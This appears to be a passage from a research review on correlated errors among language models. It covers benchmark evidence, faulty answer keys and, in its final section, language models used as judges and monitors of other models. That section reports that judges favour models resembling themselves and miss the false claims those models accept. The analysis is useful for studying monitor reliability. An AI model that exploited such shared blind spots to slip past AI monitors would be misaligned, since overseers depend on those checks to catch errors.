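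Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 newer models on ten benchmarks and accounted for tempting options in another way. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to a question coincide, and counted only agreement above that rate. Pairs that wrote more differently in open-ended chats shared somewhat fewer wrong answers (the average rank correlation was −0.22 after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning).

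Some shared mistakes therefore depend on the pair of models and can't come from the question alone. But this baseline removes any mistake common to all models, including one they all learned from the same web pages, so it can't measure the error shared by the whole group.

### Less independent error or more shared error

If models shared only a signal and their errors were independent, two wrong answers should match no more often than expected from the answer options alone. Evidence from Kohli and Tieman and Markou suggests that models do share some errors. Removing independent errors makes shared errors a larger fraction of those that remain, so a larger fraction in stronger models doesn't show that shared errors have increased.

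In an invented example, two models answer 1,000 questions with four options each. Some questions are traps, on which both models choose the same wrong option. On the rest, the models err independently, and a model that errs picks one of the three wrong options at random.

| Pair | Traps | Error rate on other questions | Accuracy | Both wrong | Same wrong option | Share of joint errors | *κ*<sub>p</sub> |
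|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak models | 40 | 30% | 67% | 126 | 69 | 54% | 0.10 |
| Stronger, same traps | 40 | 10% | 86% | 50 | 43 | 87% | 0.28 |
| Stronger, more traps | 80 | 15% | 78% | 101 | 87 | 86% | 0.33 |

Both measures rise sharply in the second row, although the models share no new errors. Shared error doubles in the third row, but the measure Kim and colleagues used is almost the same as in the second.

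The absolute number of common mistakes distinguishes the two cases, because it falls from 69 to 43 when only independent error shrinks and rises to 87 when shared error grows. One can also subtract the common mistakes that are coincidences. With three wrong options, models that err at random give different wrong answers twice as often as the same one. The weak models gave different wrong answers to 126 − 69 = 57 questions, so about 29 of their 69 common mistakes were coincidences, which leaves the 40 traps.

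Comparing weak and strong models on the same questions would be even more informative. If strong models share a mistake on a question that weak models answered correctly or in many different ways, the shared error is new. For example, weak models might guess at random where quokkas live, while stronger ones have all learned the same popular misconception. The total number of shared errors could also fall while a few new ones appear, which only this comparison would reveal. The leaderboards publish models' answers to each question, so researchers could do this without running any new models.

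Without such a comparison, we can only assume that growing capability removes errors specific to one model faster than shared ones. *Three Ceilings* (2026), an economic analysis of markets for expert services, makes this assumption explicitly and cites Goel and colleagues and Kim and colleagues in support, but those studies' results would look much the same if shared errors were increasing.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) shows the same effect with a different kind of noise, using rough numerical estimates from 15 small models that answered each question many times. After a model's average error on a question was subtracted, the remaining errors in its repeated answers were almost uncorrelated. But the average errors of two models had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 when a few extreme questions were given less weight.

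Errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of about 0.9. By Spearman's formula, single answers from two different models should therefore have an error correlation of about 0.75, and averaging many answers from each model raises it to 0.83. Averaging removes random noise, which makes the estimates more accurate and their errors more alike without adding any shared error. However, this noise comes from random choices made while the model writes its answer, not from its training data.

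### Newer models and wrong answer keys

Most of the models in the two 2025 studies are now old. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of language models predicted that all 67 would fail on only 2.1%.

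Pairwise correlations can't determine how often all the models in a group miss the same question. Suppose three models each miss two of four questions. If they miss questions 1 and 2, 1 and 3, and 1 and 4, every pair shares one miss, and all three miss question 1. If they miss 1 and 2, 1 and 3, and 2 and 3, every pair still shares one miss, but they never all miss the same question.

The 5.2% comes from one group of models at one time. Showing a trend would require the same count for equally large groups of weaker and stronger models. The count also didn't require the models to give the same wrong answer. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that four models from different families never agreed on a wrong answer across 530 mathematics problems, but did on six of 198 graduate-level science questions.

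One of those six was hardly a mistake. All four models gave the heat released by a reaction as 1,900 kilojoules per mole, and the answer key gave the same quantity as 11.44 kilojoules per gram. Such cases matter more as models improve, because when the key is wrong, a strong model is more likely than a weak one to give the true answer and have it marked as an error.

Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 answers in an answer key are wrong. Two weak models that each independently give the true answer 60% of the time will both be marked wrong for giving it on about seven of those 20 questions. For two strong models that give the true answer 95% of the time, the number is about 18. A faulty key can therefore make shared mistakes appear to increase as models get stronger, even in absolute number.

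Faulty answer keys may be common enough to affect measures of shared mistakes. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), three vision-language models agreed on an answer that differed from the key for 8.9% of the 1,500 questions in one benchmark, which is of the same order as separate estimates of its label error rate. In the study of numerical estimates, by contrast, removing suspicious answers from the key changed the models' shared error by only about 5%.

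*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes a more careful approach, in which experts sort apparent errors into mistakes by the model, mistakes by the grading software and faults in the benchmark. Any count of the mistakes that the strongest models share needs this step, because these models make so few real mistakes.

Forecasts of future events avoid wrong answer keys, but their errors can correlate simply because the events are uncertain. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites values of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Two perfect forecasters who both gave a 30% chance of rain would have identical errors whether or not it rained, so part of the models' correlation may come from events that nobody could have predicted with certainty.

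### Models that judge other models

Developers increasingly use language models to grade and monitor other models, but a judge can't correct a mistake that it would make itself. Kim and colleagues used some models' answers as the answer key for grading others. These judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they marked shared wrong answers as correct. They underrated more accurate models because they marked right answers as wrong when their own answers were wrong.

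Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers without seeing the answer key. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. In a separate experiment, strong models learned more from a weaker model's labels when the two models were less similar.

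Adding more judges helps little if they make the same mistakes. Kohli calculates the number of independent votes that a panel is worth as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

where *k* is the number of judges and *φ̄* the average correlation between their errors. For nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 2.18. The panel was right on 72.0% of the questions, and its best member alone on 71.8%. On another dataset, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 percentage points.

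These results might suggest choosing judges mainly for their independence, but accuracy can matter more. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the rate at which two models both accept a false claim as

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where *p* is each model's error rate on false claims and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. With error rates of 10% and a correlation of 0.36, both accept 4.2% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 3.3%, while halving the error rates reduces it to 2.0%.

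Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models, using simple classifiers to read the models' judgements from their internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that rate rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

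The same formula shows why more similar mistakes can be a problem even when there are fewer of them. If each model's error rate falls from 10% to 5% while the correlation between their errors rises from 0.36 to 0.6, the share of false claims that both models accept falls from 4.2% to 3.1%. But when one model accepts a false claim, the other now fails to catch it 62% of the time, up from 42%.
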